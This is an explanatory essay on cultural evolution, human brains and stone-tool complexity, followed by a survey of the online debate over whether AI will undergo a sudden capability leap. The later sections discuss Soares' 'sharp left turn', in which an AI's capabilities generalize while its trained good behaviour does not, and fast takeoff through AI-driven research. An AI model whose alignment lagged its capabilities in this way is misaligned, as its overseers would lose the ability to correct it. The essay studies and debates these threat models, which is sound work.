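With α/β = 7 and s = ½, the critical population rises from 616 to about 380,000. Children have more time with their parents than with the best hunter in the region, so the true threshold probably lies between the results of the two equations. But that range is too wide for us to determine from the model whether 800 learners were too few.

Henrich and colleagues have better evidence on how people learn. They say the studies Vaesen and colleagues cite describe learning in two stages. Children first learn from their parents, and later switch to someone more successful if they see one. Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. This is much closer to copying the best than to copying parents alone.

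Laboratory experiments also support the mechanism. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which people learned an unfamiliar task and the size of their group, or how well its members were connected, affected how much skill built up. One of these, published in 2013 by Maxime Derex and colleagues, tested the effect of group size on cultural complexity. Henrich and colleagues count it as a demonstration of the "Tasmanian effect" in their reply, which Derex co-signed. Such experiments can show that larger groups retain more when people can see who is doing well, but not how often people could see that in Tasmania 5,000 years ago.

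The evidence from real societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two of them supported an effect of population size. Four found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, which makes sense if people carry more specialized gear when a failed hunt would be dangerous. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard is one of Henrich's critics, so bias toward this result is unlikely. Specialization could also explain it, however, because larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith has more time to practise and master harder techniques.

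Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies counted the wrong population. Their theory concerns everyone who shares information, so a small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a very large pool. The objection is fair, and Henrich had defined N this way from the start. But it makes the theory harder to test, because when a critic finds a small group with complex tools, a defender can always reply that the group had more contacts than the census shows.

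In genetics, effective population size describes how strongly chance affects which variants survive. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* applies the measure to culture and finds that it can fall well below the headcount when many people learn from one person. Henrich's villagers, who all copy the same net-maker, would have a very small effective population however many of them there were. Henrich's N is a different quantity, the size of the pool the best teacher comes from, so estimating one from archaeological evidence doesn't provide an estimate of the other.

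Researchers also have no agreed measure of complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* lists models that define it as usefulness, difficulty of copying or number of parts. A bow has more parts than a club and is probably harder to copy, but a long song has no parts that an archaeologist could count.

### One threshold or many

In Henrich's equation, each skill has its own critical population. A pool of 1,000 learners can maintain skills with α/β up to about 7.5, and a pool of a million can maintain skills up to about 14.4, so a thousand times as many people can maintain skills about twice as hard on this scale. The equation has no single population size at which culture as a whole begins to accumulate.

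Henrich's model may not even describe unlimited growth. Above the critical population, a skill improves by the same amount in every generation forever, because α is the same however skilled the teacher is. But Henrich explains decline by saying that people fall back on simpler skills that are easier to copy, which implies that α falls as skills become simpler. α should then rise as skills become more complex, until improvement stops. Henrich seems to accept this, since he expects larger populations to reach "higher equilibrium levels" of skill, which would still be limits.

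For culture as a whole to start growing rapidly, skills have to help produce other skills. Combining them could have a very strong effect, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of skills. Ten skills make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Suppose that in each generation people lose a tenth of their skills, and each pair has a 1 in 500 chance of yielding a new one. A culture with 40 skills loses 4 and gains fewer than 2, so it shrinks. One with 200 loses 20 and gains about 40, so it grows. Gains equal losses at 101 skills.

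*Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2020) analyses a model of this kind, in which items can disappear as well as combine. The number of items grows very little for a long time and then rises explosively. In such a model, the threshold is a certain number of items, so two groups with equally good teachers and equally inventive members could end up on opposite sides of it. This resembles Kulveit's story of the missing spell, except that the group has too few ideas rather than lacking a particular one.

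Population can provide another feedback. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate groups that develop their own repertoires. Migrants bring these repertoires together, so people can combine ideas that had never been in the same place. Some of the new combinations let the land support more people, and a larger population supports a larger repertoire. In this model, a small change in population has a disproportionately large effect on culture, whereas in Henrich's equation doubling the population adds only about 0.7β to the rate of improvement.

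A better net, for example, could feed more children, some of whom would grow up to improve the net or find another use for its knots. People could live for a very long time just short of the point where this loop sustains itself. A few good inventions or a more favorable climate could then move them past it without any change in their brains.

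## Brains, culture and the pace of change in the human record

If a good net or a milder climate could get people past the threshold, their brains need not have been very unusual. Cannell credits culture rather than the brain, which is partly right. He also calls the change abrupt, but that depends heavily on the timescale.

### Children and apes on the same tests

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, no comparative psychologist had tested so many great apes before. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* lists several of the physical tasks, in which the children and apes had to remember where food was, choose the larger quantity or pick a tool that would work. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's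 gaze, understand pointing or copy a solution they had just seen.

The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, getting roughly two thirds right. On the social tasks, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about one third. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. They proposed that young children have special social skills and use them to learn the rest from other people.

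That would fit Cannell's argument, but the tests can't show how much of the children's social advantage was inborn, because the children had already spent two and a half years with people who talked to them and pointed at things. The apes also had to read the gestures of another species, and apes do better in some other experiments. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that looked towards the place where someone would wrongly expect to find an object.

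A more serious problem is that the tests may not be very sensitive. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. Ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, did too. If ravens and chimpanzees score about the same on these tests, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that their brains are alike.

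### A scaled-up primate brain

The anatomical evidence for Cannell's view is better. A human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the usual primate proportion of those neurons is in the cerebral cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that only the total number of neurons is remarkable. Humans have about three times as many as gorillas or orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, so Cannell's "scaled up a little" is an understatement.

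Neither brain size nor the total number of neurons explains human ability by itself. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has about 16 billion. Brain size relative to body size is no better a guide, because it would rank capuchin monkeys above gorillas, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that their abilities don't follow that order.

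Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, grew more than the rest of the human brain. It makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex, 17 percent of a chimpanzee's and about 10 percent of a small monkey's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. This could mean that humans have an unusually large prefrontal cortex, or that its share rises in any primate as the brain grows. *A Brain for Speech* favours a version of the second explanation, in which the prefrontal cortex expands together with other higher-order areas.

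The human brain could work differently from other primates' brains even if every proportion followed the primate rule. Neuron counts don't show how the neurons connect, and tripling their number may make new abilities possible. The counts are therefore compatible with Turchin's claim that humans gained a new control over their own associations, but they don't support it.

### Apes with culture and children without language

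Apes raised by people have not come close to human children in language, which suggests that culture doesn't explain the whole difference between them. Around 1950, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki at home. After years of training, she could say about four words. Chimpanzees in later projects learned a hundred or more signs, but rarely used them in anything like a sentence.

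Part of the difference is in how humans control the voice. Humans have direct nerve connections from the cortex to the nerve cells that control the larynx, which are sparse or absent in other primates. People with one damaged copy of the FOXP2 gene have severe trouble with speech. The human version of the gene's protein differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids, and Neanderthals had both changes.

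Humans also seem adapted to teach and to learn from teaching. Infants follow a pointing finger before they can talk, and adults everywhere slow down or exaggerate to show a child how to do something. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, describes an experiment in which people made sharp stone flakes more efficiently when someone taught them with gestures or words. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn flaking even from full demonstrations, although four animals are too few to settle what the species can do.

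All these adaptations help people acquire culture. Cannell could therefore be right that culture accounts for most of the change, even if he is wrong that the human brain is a standard one.

The opposite test would be to study children who grow up without language. The best-known case is Genie, whom the Los Angeles authorities found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her alone in a room for most of her life. She later learned many words but never mastered grammar. Her case can't isolate the effect of language, because her father had also beaten and underfed her, and nobody could rule out an earlier disability.

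Deaf children raised in loving families but without a sign language are a better test. Many invent gestures of their own, known as homesign. When schools in Nicaragua brought such children together in the late 1970s, the pupils began to build a shared sign language, which younger pupils soon made more regular. No group of apes has done anything similar.

Homesign also has limits. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money. The homesigners used their fingers to communicate numbers, but often held up the wrong number for sets larger than three. Turchin's scout, who counts men in a cave by bending his fingers, had therefore probably learned to count that way from other people.

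These cases show that particular abilities depend on language, and that children will create a language if they have one another to communicate with. They don't show what a human without culture would be like, because the homesigners lived among tools, markets and relatives who could talk.

### Brains and culture driving each other

Brains and culture may be linked explanations rather than competing ones. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes that natural selection favoured larger brains because they could store and manage more knowledge, whether an animal worked it out or learned it from others. A larger brain is more useful when others have a lot to teach.

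Suppose extra brain tissue reduces an animal's offspring by 5 percent but lets it learn an additional tenth of the skills in its group, each of which adds 1 percent more offspring. In a group with 10 skills, the gain is only 1 percent, so the animal has fewer offspring overall, while in a group with 100 skills the gain is 10 percent and it has more. Larger brains then keep more skills in circulation, so the next increase in brain size also leads to more offspring.

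In most species this process stops early, because brains use a lot of energy and learners run out of useful things to learn. Muthukrishna and colleagues' model allows a runaway increase only under a narrow range of conditions. Simulations in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also produced a runaway increase, which was more likely when some learned behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

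Models show that such a feedback could happen, but evidence that it did happen has to come from real animals. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are fairly sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar, and the Sumatrans solved problems better. The hypothesis predicts this result, but two species provide only one comparison, and their home islands differ in other ways, such as how reliably they provide fruit. Comparisons across many species are stronger evidence. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* cites one by Street and colleagues, which found that brain size and social learning tend to go together across 184 primate species, though this correlation can't show which came first.

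The timing does not easily fit a simple version of the hypothesis. *Homo erectus* had a brain about twice the size of a chimpanzee's well over a million years ago, but stone tools provide clear evidence of accumulated knowledge only later. Either people were already accumulating knowledge that left no trace, or ordinary social learning and other pressures, such as the need to find scattered food, were enough to start brain growth.

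### Skills that animals learn but don't invent

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 challenged many researchers' view that only humans could learn things from others that they couldn't have worked out alone.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The experimenters could train demonstrator bees only by temporarily placing a reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without a reward for the first step.

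All five successful bees had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Another five bees were paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes, and none of them succeeded. The learners may therefore have experienced the task as one action, which would make the result less impressive than "two steps" suggests. They still learned something no bee had discovered.

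van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. Nobody solved it in three months, although some broke the lid off in the first week and helped themselves. A theft at the university cost the researchers hundreds of recorded attempts, so the evidence of how hard the animals tried rests partly on what observers remember seeing.

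The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. By the researchers' most cautious estimate, an average female who had watched ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times faster than one who had watched none. They don't claim to know whether the learners copied the actions or only noticed which objects mattered.

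Failing to invent a skill in three months doesn't show that an animal can't invent it. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes other chimpanzees that, without a demonstrator, eventually found nearly all the ways of getting at some bait. The bigger limitation of both experiments is that people invented the skills the bees and chimpanzees learned. Neither experiment tested whether the animals would improve those skills and pass the improvements on.

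Pigeons come closer to accumulating improvements. When experimenters repeatedly replaced one bird in a pair flying home, the changing pairs found better routes than fixed pairs or single birds. However, one pigeon could in principle have found the final route alone.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman give a different account of what sets human culture apart. They compare it with animal cultures and with other ways parents influence offspring without changing their genes. They conclude that accumulation and accurate copying occur elsewhere too, but that other systems run out of new variants while human culture doesn't seem to. They suggest the difference lies in how people think about what they do, including their ability to plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals.

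If so, human brains are less standard than Cannell claims. People can use a skill as one step towards something else, as Turchin's tool-makers did, whereas pigeons may improve a route over generations and still use it only to fly home.

In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) makes a similar distinction within human technology. People can improve how they use a natural effect they already know, for example by reshaping a bow so that it stores more energy. They can also start using a new effect, such as the way heat turns ore into metal. Derex argues that the second process makes human culture open-ended, because people can then improve how they use each new effect.

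Open-endedness is hard to test because nobody can observe a culture long enough to prove that it has no limit. The proposal also doesn't explain why only humans became open-ended. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* mentions a model by Denton and colleagues in which a species must overcome several barriers. If there were four independent barriers and one species in ten overcame each, only one in 10,000 would overcome them all.

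### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone tools can help date when human culture began to accumulate, because the steps in making one can be roughly counted. Paige and Perreault's *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (2024) used 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back*. Each step is a distinct action, such as striking with a hard stone, turning the piece being worked to find a new edge, or heating it so it flakes better.

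They compared these sequences with what is possible without cumulative culture. Chimpanzees in the Congo make a brush-tipped probe for termite fishing in five steps and restore the brush in a sixth. In a separate experiment, researchers struck flakes from randomly chosen places on a stone, which produced shapes like handaxes in sequences of up to five steps. Together with sequences from novice human toolmakers, these examples gave a baseline of one to six steps.

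Until 1.8 million years ago, making a tool took 2 to 4 steps, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. From then until about 600,000 years ago, it took 4 to 7. After that, it took 5 to 18, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

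That date depends on where one sets the baseline. Two years earlier, Paige used a similar method in his dissertation and dated the first tools above the baseline to about 1.8 million years ago, largely because one Ugandan site had a seven-step sequence. A difference of one step therefore moves the date by more than a million years.

Dating the acceleration is harder still. Paige initially estimated that it happened between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago. But only 12 of the 56 sequences in the dissertation were older than 770,000 years, and a period with more sites is more likely to yield an exceptional tool. When he used fewer of the recent sites to correct for this, the range widened to almost the whole record, from the present to 3.39 million years ago, though the past million years remained the most likely period.

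The increase itself seems real. Extra sites raise the chance of finding a record-breaking tool, but they shouldn't raise the median. In the dissertation, the median was 5 steps before about 800,000 years ago and 10 between then and the end of the last ice age. Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps, within the range for modern humans of the same period, so the two species probably inherited the ability to make such tools from a common ancestor.

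Stone tools are also only part of what people made. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures might have become complex earlier and left no trace. Such lost artifacts could only move the true date earlier.

Long before the increase, people made simple tools for a very long time. The earliest widespread toolmaking tradition was the Oldowan. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found that no gap between its dated African sites was long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill. Toolmakers who continually reinvented the skill could have left the same record. But if they passed it on, a tradition can last a million years without accumulating much, as the simple model predicts for a culture below the threshold.

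### Years, generations and evolutionary time

Later changes came much faster. The table assumes 25 years per generation.

| Change | Years ago | Generations ago | Share of the time since the first known stone tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known stone tools | 3.3 million | 132,000 | 100% |
| Tools well above the baseline | 600,000 | 24,000 | 18% |
| First farming | about 11,500 | 460 | 0.35% |
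| First writing | about 5,300 | 210 | 0.16% |
| Gutenberg's press | about 575 | 23 | 0.02% |

At first, toolmaking grew more complex too slowly for anyone to notice. The longest sequence grew from 7 steps to 18 over roughly 590,000 years, an average of one new step every 54,000 years, or more than 2,000 generations.

Even the slow growth in the threshold model is much faster than this record shows. At 2 percent a generation, knowledge would have doubled nearly 700 times over the last 600,000 years, but the median number of steps doubled about once. Steps don't measure knowledge directly, but that can't explain such a large mismatch. Either people stayed barely above the threshold for most of this time, or they kept losing the knowledge they gained or running into limits.

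The same change was abrupt on an evolutionary timescale. Animals have existed for about 600 million years, and 600,000 years is a thousandth of that. A biologist comparing fossils from widely spaced periods would see apes with simple tools in one layer and cities in the next.

Much of that contrast comes from the last 12,000 years, after human brains had stopped growing. People in several regions began farming independently within a few thousand years of one another, after perhaps 300,000 years in which no *Homo sapiens* is known to have farmed. A warmer, steadier climate probably helped, as did what foragers had already learned about plants. Writing then let people store more than they could remember, and printing made copies cheap. The human record therefore contains several accelerations, and the fastest did not require a new kind of brain.

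## The argument that AI will not repeat the transition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw on the same human record to warn that a modest change in AI might bring a sudden leap. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with broadly similar brains, yet only humans built cities. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that a modest change in minds can bring such a leap.

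Yudkowsky made part of this case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that gains in intelligence had not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. An AI working on its own design might progress faster than evolution did, because each gain would help it find the next, whereas smarter brains did not make natural selection better at finding improvements.

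In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares describes what he calls the sharp left turn, in which he expects an AI's abilities to spread far beyond its training while the good behaviour its developers trained into it doesn't spread as far. His evidence for both parts comes from human evolution. People learned rocket engineering and reached the moon with brains that had evolved for other things. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but people who came to understand this didn't make having more descendants their goal, and many of them use contraception.

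Both men argue from a single case in which brains and culture changed together. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who also expects a sudden leap, concedes that people with modern brains went on hunting and gathering for thousands of years. The delay may have been closer to 300,000 years. Such a long delay is hard to explain if the brain alone caused the leap.

### Cannell's argument in four premises

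Cannell never set out his argument step by step, but his post and comments come to roughly this:

1. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes because of culture, not because of a new kind of brain.
2. Culture turned animals whose learning died with them into animals whose learning accumulates, and limited learners into universal ones.
3. No further level exists beyond accumulation and universality.
4. AI learns from human culture, so it starts on the far side of this change.

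Therefore AI will not repeat the leap.

If "the leap" means the change from losing knowledge to accumulating it, the conclusion follows easily, and few people would dispute it. But Cannell was arguing that AI would not bring a sudden gain of comparable size from any cause. That argument works only if the third premise rules out every other cause, which is a strong requirement.

Most of Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* doesn't support the argument that AI will not repeat the transition. Cannell argues at length that the brain is close to Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. A reader asked whether that was also true of animal brains. If so, efficiency didn't stop humans from pulling ahead of other animals. If not, Cannell has to explain what makes the human brain different. The main difference his post offers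 is culture.

### How much culture explains

Cannell wrote in a comment that a human brain raised by animals would be "just" a smart animal. He roughly estimated that a human brain gets about ten times as much effective training as a chimpanzee's, with a factor of three from its size, a factor of two from its longer development, and a "bit" from changes in its design. To reach ten, the "bit" would have to be a factor of about 1.7. That is small compared with the effect of civilization, but it doesn't quite fit his statement elsewhere that the human brain has no design advance worth mentioning.

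A reader also challenged Cannell with a 2013 study by Han and colleagues, which found that mice learned several tasks better after receiving human glial progenitor cells, which develop into the brain's support cells. In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his posts on the forum LessWrong, Cannell admits that he would not have predicted this. He suggests that the improvement might require extra energy, which could make it worthwhile only in larger brains. A few learning tests in mice can't establish what made humans unusual, but they are a reason to doubt that human brain tissue differs from other animals' brain tissue only in quantity.

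Ruthenis thought that both the brain's design and its training mattered, and that their exact proportions made little difference. This seems right, because even if culture accounts for most of the human leap, the next leap could come from a better design.

### Two kinds of universality

Accumulating knowledge and becoming universal are separate changes, and Cannell uses "universal" in two ways. Sometimes he means that people are programmable. Like a computer but unlike a dog, a person with enough paper, time and patience can follow any explicit instructions. At other times he means that the brain is a universal learning machine, whose basic design could learn anything if it were large enough.

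By Cannell's own account, universal learning is much older than humans. He says that all mammal brains share the same core design, that a mouse brain has every important component on a smaller scale, and that several other species are generally intelligent but lack full language. If so, only programmability could have arrived with human culture.

This creates a difficulty for him, because if a mouse and a human are both universal learners, two minds at the same level of universality can differ enormously in ability. So we can't infer from the absence of a higher level how far one mind can surpass another.

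One commenter on his post defended him by calling the human transition a "meta-ability", an ability to acquire new abilities. The commenter argued that writing and science came later and depended on it, and that there may be no other meta-ability to gain. A critic replied that a larger brain or a good mathematical idea also speeds up the search for new abilities. The commenter is right that later inventions depended on the human transition, since nobody could have invented printing without language. But a transition that depends on an earlier one can still be important. The evolution of complex bodies depended on the eukaryotic cell and was still a very large change.

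### Candidates for a further level

Nathan Helm-Burger, another reader, agreed that learning has a limited number of levels but thought there were one or two more. Someone might add capacity to a brain that had nearly filled up and was learning more slowly, or rewire it on a large scale, for instance by turning half of the visual cortex over to mathematical reasoning. He expected either could turn an impressive mathematician into the greatest in history. A different critic proposed an agent that could inspect its own workings, change one part and run the old and new versions side by side.

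Another suggestion was that an AI might find a much more efficient form of civilization, since people have lived in societies of millions for only a short time and have tried few ways of organizing them. Of the candidates, this is the closest to what Turchin meant by a metasystem transition, because it would put existing units under a new kind of control.

Cannell replied that a bigger brain brings diminishing returns if it still has only one lifetime of experience to learn from. In his view, only culture changed how learning scales, by tying the experience each mind can learn from to the size of the population. He added that this would have been a radical change even if that experience grew more slowly than the population.

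We can put his point in a simple formula. Suppose an isolated brain learns from one lifetime of experience, while a member of a culture of N people has access to

N^k lifetimes

where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0, nothing passes between people. If k is 1, everything does. In a culture of a million people, k = 0.3 gives each learner the equivalent of about 63 lifetimes, and k = 0.6 gives about 4,000, which is 63 times as much again.

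Cannell would count a rise in the scaling factor from 0 to 0.3 as the transition and a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 as only an improvement, although each multiplies the available experience by 63. He also says that the most important inventions in history raised this factor. So a culture could make several leaps of this size and remain at the same level.

The formula has a ceiling, because people can't share more experience than they have. Cannell and one reader disagreed about how much room is left below it. The reader pointed out that when a great scientist or engineer dies, most of their intuition and skill dies too, since language can carry only what is easy to compress. Cannell agreed but thought that people had already recorded much of what matters most. Nobody has measured how much room is left, and the gap between the two views could be a factor of two or a factor of a thousand. The reader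 also thought that AI systems able to copy or merge minds would go well beyond language.

Another critic rejected the assumption that experience is what limits learning. Mathematicians can set themselves new problems without observing anything new. AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, also made its own training data. Cannell points out that it needed far more games than any human expert plays, and that Go is a tiny world in which a small network can predict everything. Both points are fair, but AlphaZero didn't have to wait for other players to play those games, so its learning wasn't limited by a population in the way Cannell's formula implies. How widely this objection applies depends on how much of the real world resembles Go or mathematics in this respect.

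### What universality leaves open

A computer is either universal or not, and Cannell is right that no one knows how to build a machine with a higher level of universality. But universality doesn't determine how long a computer takes to do a task.

Suppose two clerks each have to multiply a pair of ten-digit numbers, at one simple step per second. One adds the first number to itself over and over, which can take ten billion additions, or about 300 years. The other uses long multiplication and finishes within minutes. Both clerks are universal and both get the right answer, but the difference in speed still matters.

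Memory also matters, because strict universality requires an unlimited amount, which no brain or computer has. When a critic asked whether adding memory would itself increase universality, the answer should have been yes for any real machine, at least in practice. Cannell gives a good example in his own post, writing that no engineer, however clever, is likely to get modern game software to run on a 1970s Atari console. With unlimited extra memory and time, the Atari's processor could eventually compute every frame, but a player would still see the difference.

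Speed may be enough for a very large change. Cannell puts a human's training at about a billion seconds, or 32 years, and says developers already train language models thousands of times faster than that. At a thousand times human speed, those 32 years would take 12 days. He accepts that a massive advance over the brain is possible, "but mostly just in terms of raw speed". He calculates that solar energy from the Sahara could power trillions of brain-sized AIs, each running a thousand times faster than a person. Such a population could surpass humans without a new level of universality.

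Cannell does not expect history to slow down either. In the discussion, he called a growth model by the economist David Roodman the best guide to the near future. In that model, growth accelerates until it becomes infinite in about 2047. Infinite growth is impossible in a real economy, so the model must fail at some point, but it is still a strange choice for someone whose argument is meant to reassure. A reader added that the model includes random shocks, so even Cannell should not be too surprised by a sudden change of pace.

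Cannell's main argument against a takeoff within days is about hardware. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million suitable chips, which could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a week. He also estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and assumed that each further level would take ten times as many as the last. At the high end of that range, all the chips together couldn't complete one further level in a week. With a hundred times as much computing power, they could complete two. This is a useful bound on speed, but it depends on how many chips exist and is irrelevant to whether a transition can happen only once.

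The limits of software improvement are harder to estimate. A reader asked why software couldn't improve a great deal by itself, since Einstein did far more for science than an average person whose brain performs about as much computation. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability. He added that about 100 billion people have lived, and he saw no evidence that any of them was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He concluded that human ability levels off near the top and that harmful mutations keep most people below that level.

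Another reader objected that intelligence seems to vary mainly as height does, through many common genetic variants with small effects. If so, nobody has ever had more than a fraction of the favourable combinations, and the cleverest people so far may not be near the limit. Even a real plateau among humans would be weak evidence about machines, which aren't limited by the size of a skull or the energy a body gets from food.

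Cannell may not hold the third premise in its strong form. In another exchange, a reader asked why growing from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's should unlock language while further growth unlocked nothing. He answered that larger minds would gain new skills and wisdom, but not a new scaling regime. He added that he was "not arguing that there are no more metasystems transitions", only that making brains bigger doesn't automatically produce them. That position is sensible, but much weaker than the post's claim that "there are not ever more and more levels".

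### An AI that starts with a library

Cannell's remaining premise is that AI begins inside human culture because it learns from what people have written. One commenter objected that language expresses thought but isn't thought itself, and that people never put most of their thoughts into words. Cannell replied that children can't read their parents' minds either, and that a learning system can infer the thoughts behind words much as it infers a three-dimensional world from flat images.

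The comparison with children is only partly convincing, because a child also watches people work and handles the same tools. But Cannell's argument requires only that AI start with enough accumulated knowledge to avoid building a culture from scratch, and a system that has read much of the internet has enough.

Ruthenis accepted this but drew the opposite conclusion. He agreed that AI wouldn't make a sudden leap by slowly inventing its own culture, since developers already train it on ours. But he thought the design of language models was still missing something, and that finding it would have a sharper effect because AI already has our culture. Early humans with modern brains had to wait for somebody to invent farming and writing, whereas an AI with an equally important improvement would start with what humans have already written and could skip that wait.

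Another participant suggested that developers were already supplying the missing part gradually as they turned language models into agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks. If each addition makes AI a little more capable, any sudden improvement will have less to add. Agents have since become ordinary products, which makes this gradual account more plausible than it was in 2023. But it doesn't fix the problem with Cannell's argument, because gradual changes in design can still add up to a large one.

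### Three meanings of "once"

In the exchange where he discussed cultural criticality, Cannell called the human transition a "one time event" and likened it to the change from single cells to many-celled bodies. This is a bad example because multicellularity has evolved at least 25 times. Whether the comparison fits his claim depends on what he means by "one time".

He could mean that a transition happens only once per lineage. An AI trained on human writing would then have no such threshold left to cross, just as a child who has learned to read can't learn to read for the first time again. Even then, a lineage can lose what it gained and make the transition again. Brewer's yeast, which probably had many-celled ancestors, became multicellular again in the laboratory. A lineage can also go on to a different transition, as the ancestors of ants did when they formed colonies long after evolving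 many-celled bodies.

He could mean that it happened once on Earth, which is a claim about history. Only one living species has language. But if that is because modern humans eliminated their competitors, it is weak evidence about AI, since people are spending a great deal of money to introduce it.

Cannell could also mean that a second transition is logically impossible. This fits his remark about levels of universality, and it is correct for computability, but it applies equally to the clerk who needs 300 years. He has a good case that a lineage crosses this particular threshold only once, and his claim about what computers can compute is necessarily true, but neither point rules out a different kind of leap.

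Borrowing the term "metasystem transition" doesn't support the argument that AI will not repeat the transition, because Turchin, who coined the term, expected more transitions. In *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition*, he calls them the quanta of evolution, the separate steps by which it advances, and uses past ones to speculate about the future. Last also thinks another human transition may be coming, though such forecasts may well be wrong.

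### The dispute over the sharp left turn

Quintin Pope's argument is similar to Cannell's and, on the whole, better. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that evolution changes the genome once a generation, while a brain can take billions of learning steps in a lifetime. Before culture, almost all of that learning was lost at death, so passing it on brought an enormous speed-up.

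Developers train AI by adjusting the network itself at every step and keeping the result. They don't let a model learn for a lifetime, delete it, and save only a slight change to the starting design of the next one. Pope concludes that AI has no comparable stock of wasted learning to make use of.

His argument is better because it identifies the inefficiency that culture removed, so we can check whether AI has the same one. He is largely right about training. However, a released model may solve a difficult problem in a conversation and retain nothing afterwards unless somebody saves the result, so some waste remains.

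Pope also rejects what Soares infers about goals. Someone who grows up with ice cream learns to love it because their experiences differ from an early human's, not because an early human's training has broken down in a new setting. The human case therefore doesn't show that an AI's trained behaviour will break down when its abilities suddenly increase.

He does accept that AI could take off fast by contributing to AI research or by deliberately looking for training data that gives it useful new abilities. He sees nothing in human evolution to suggest that alignment would fail in either case.

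Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in October 2023 that allowing these exceptions concedes most of what matters. He asked why progress wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude if AI could do the work of human researchers, in many copies and at high speed. Even if AI took over research one role at a time, the whole change could still fit into a few years, whereas farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones for centuries.

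Mowshowitz is right that explaining the last transition doesn't rule out a different cause for the next one. His reply is weaker on how fast the next one would be, because chips take months to make and experiments take time to run, however quickly the researchers think. A fast takeoff would be a sharp left turn only if alignment also fell behind capabilities.

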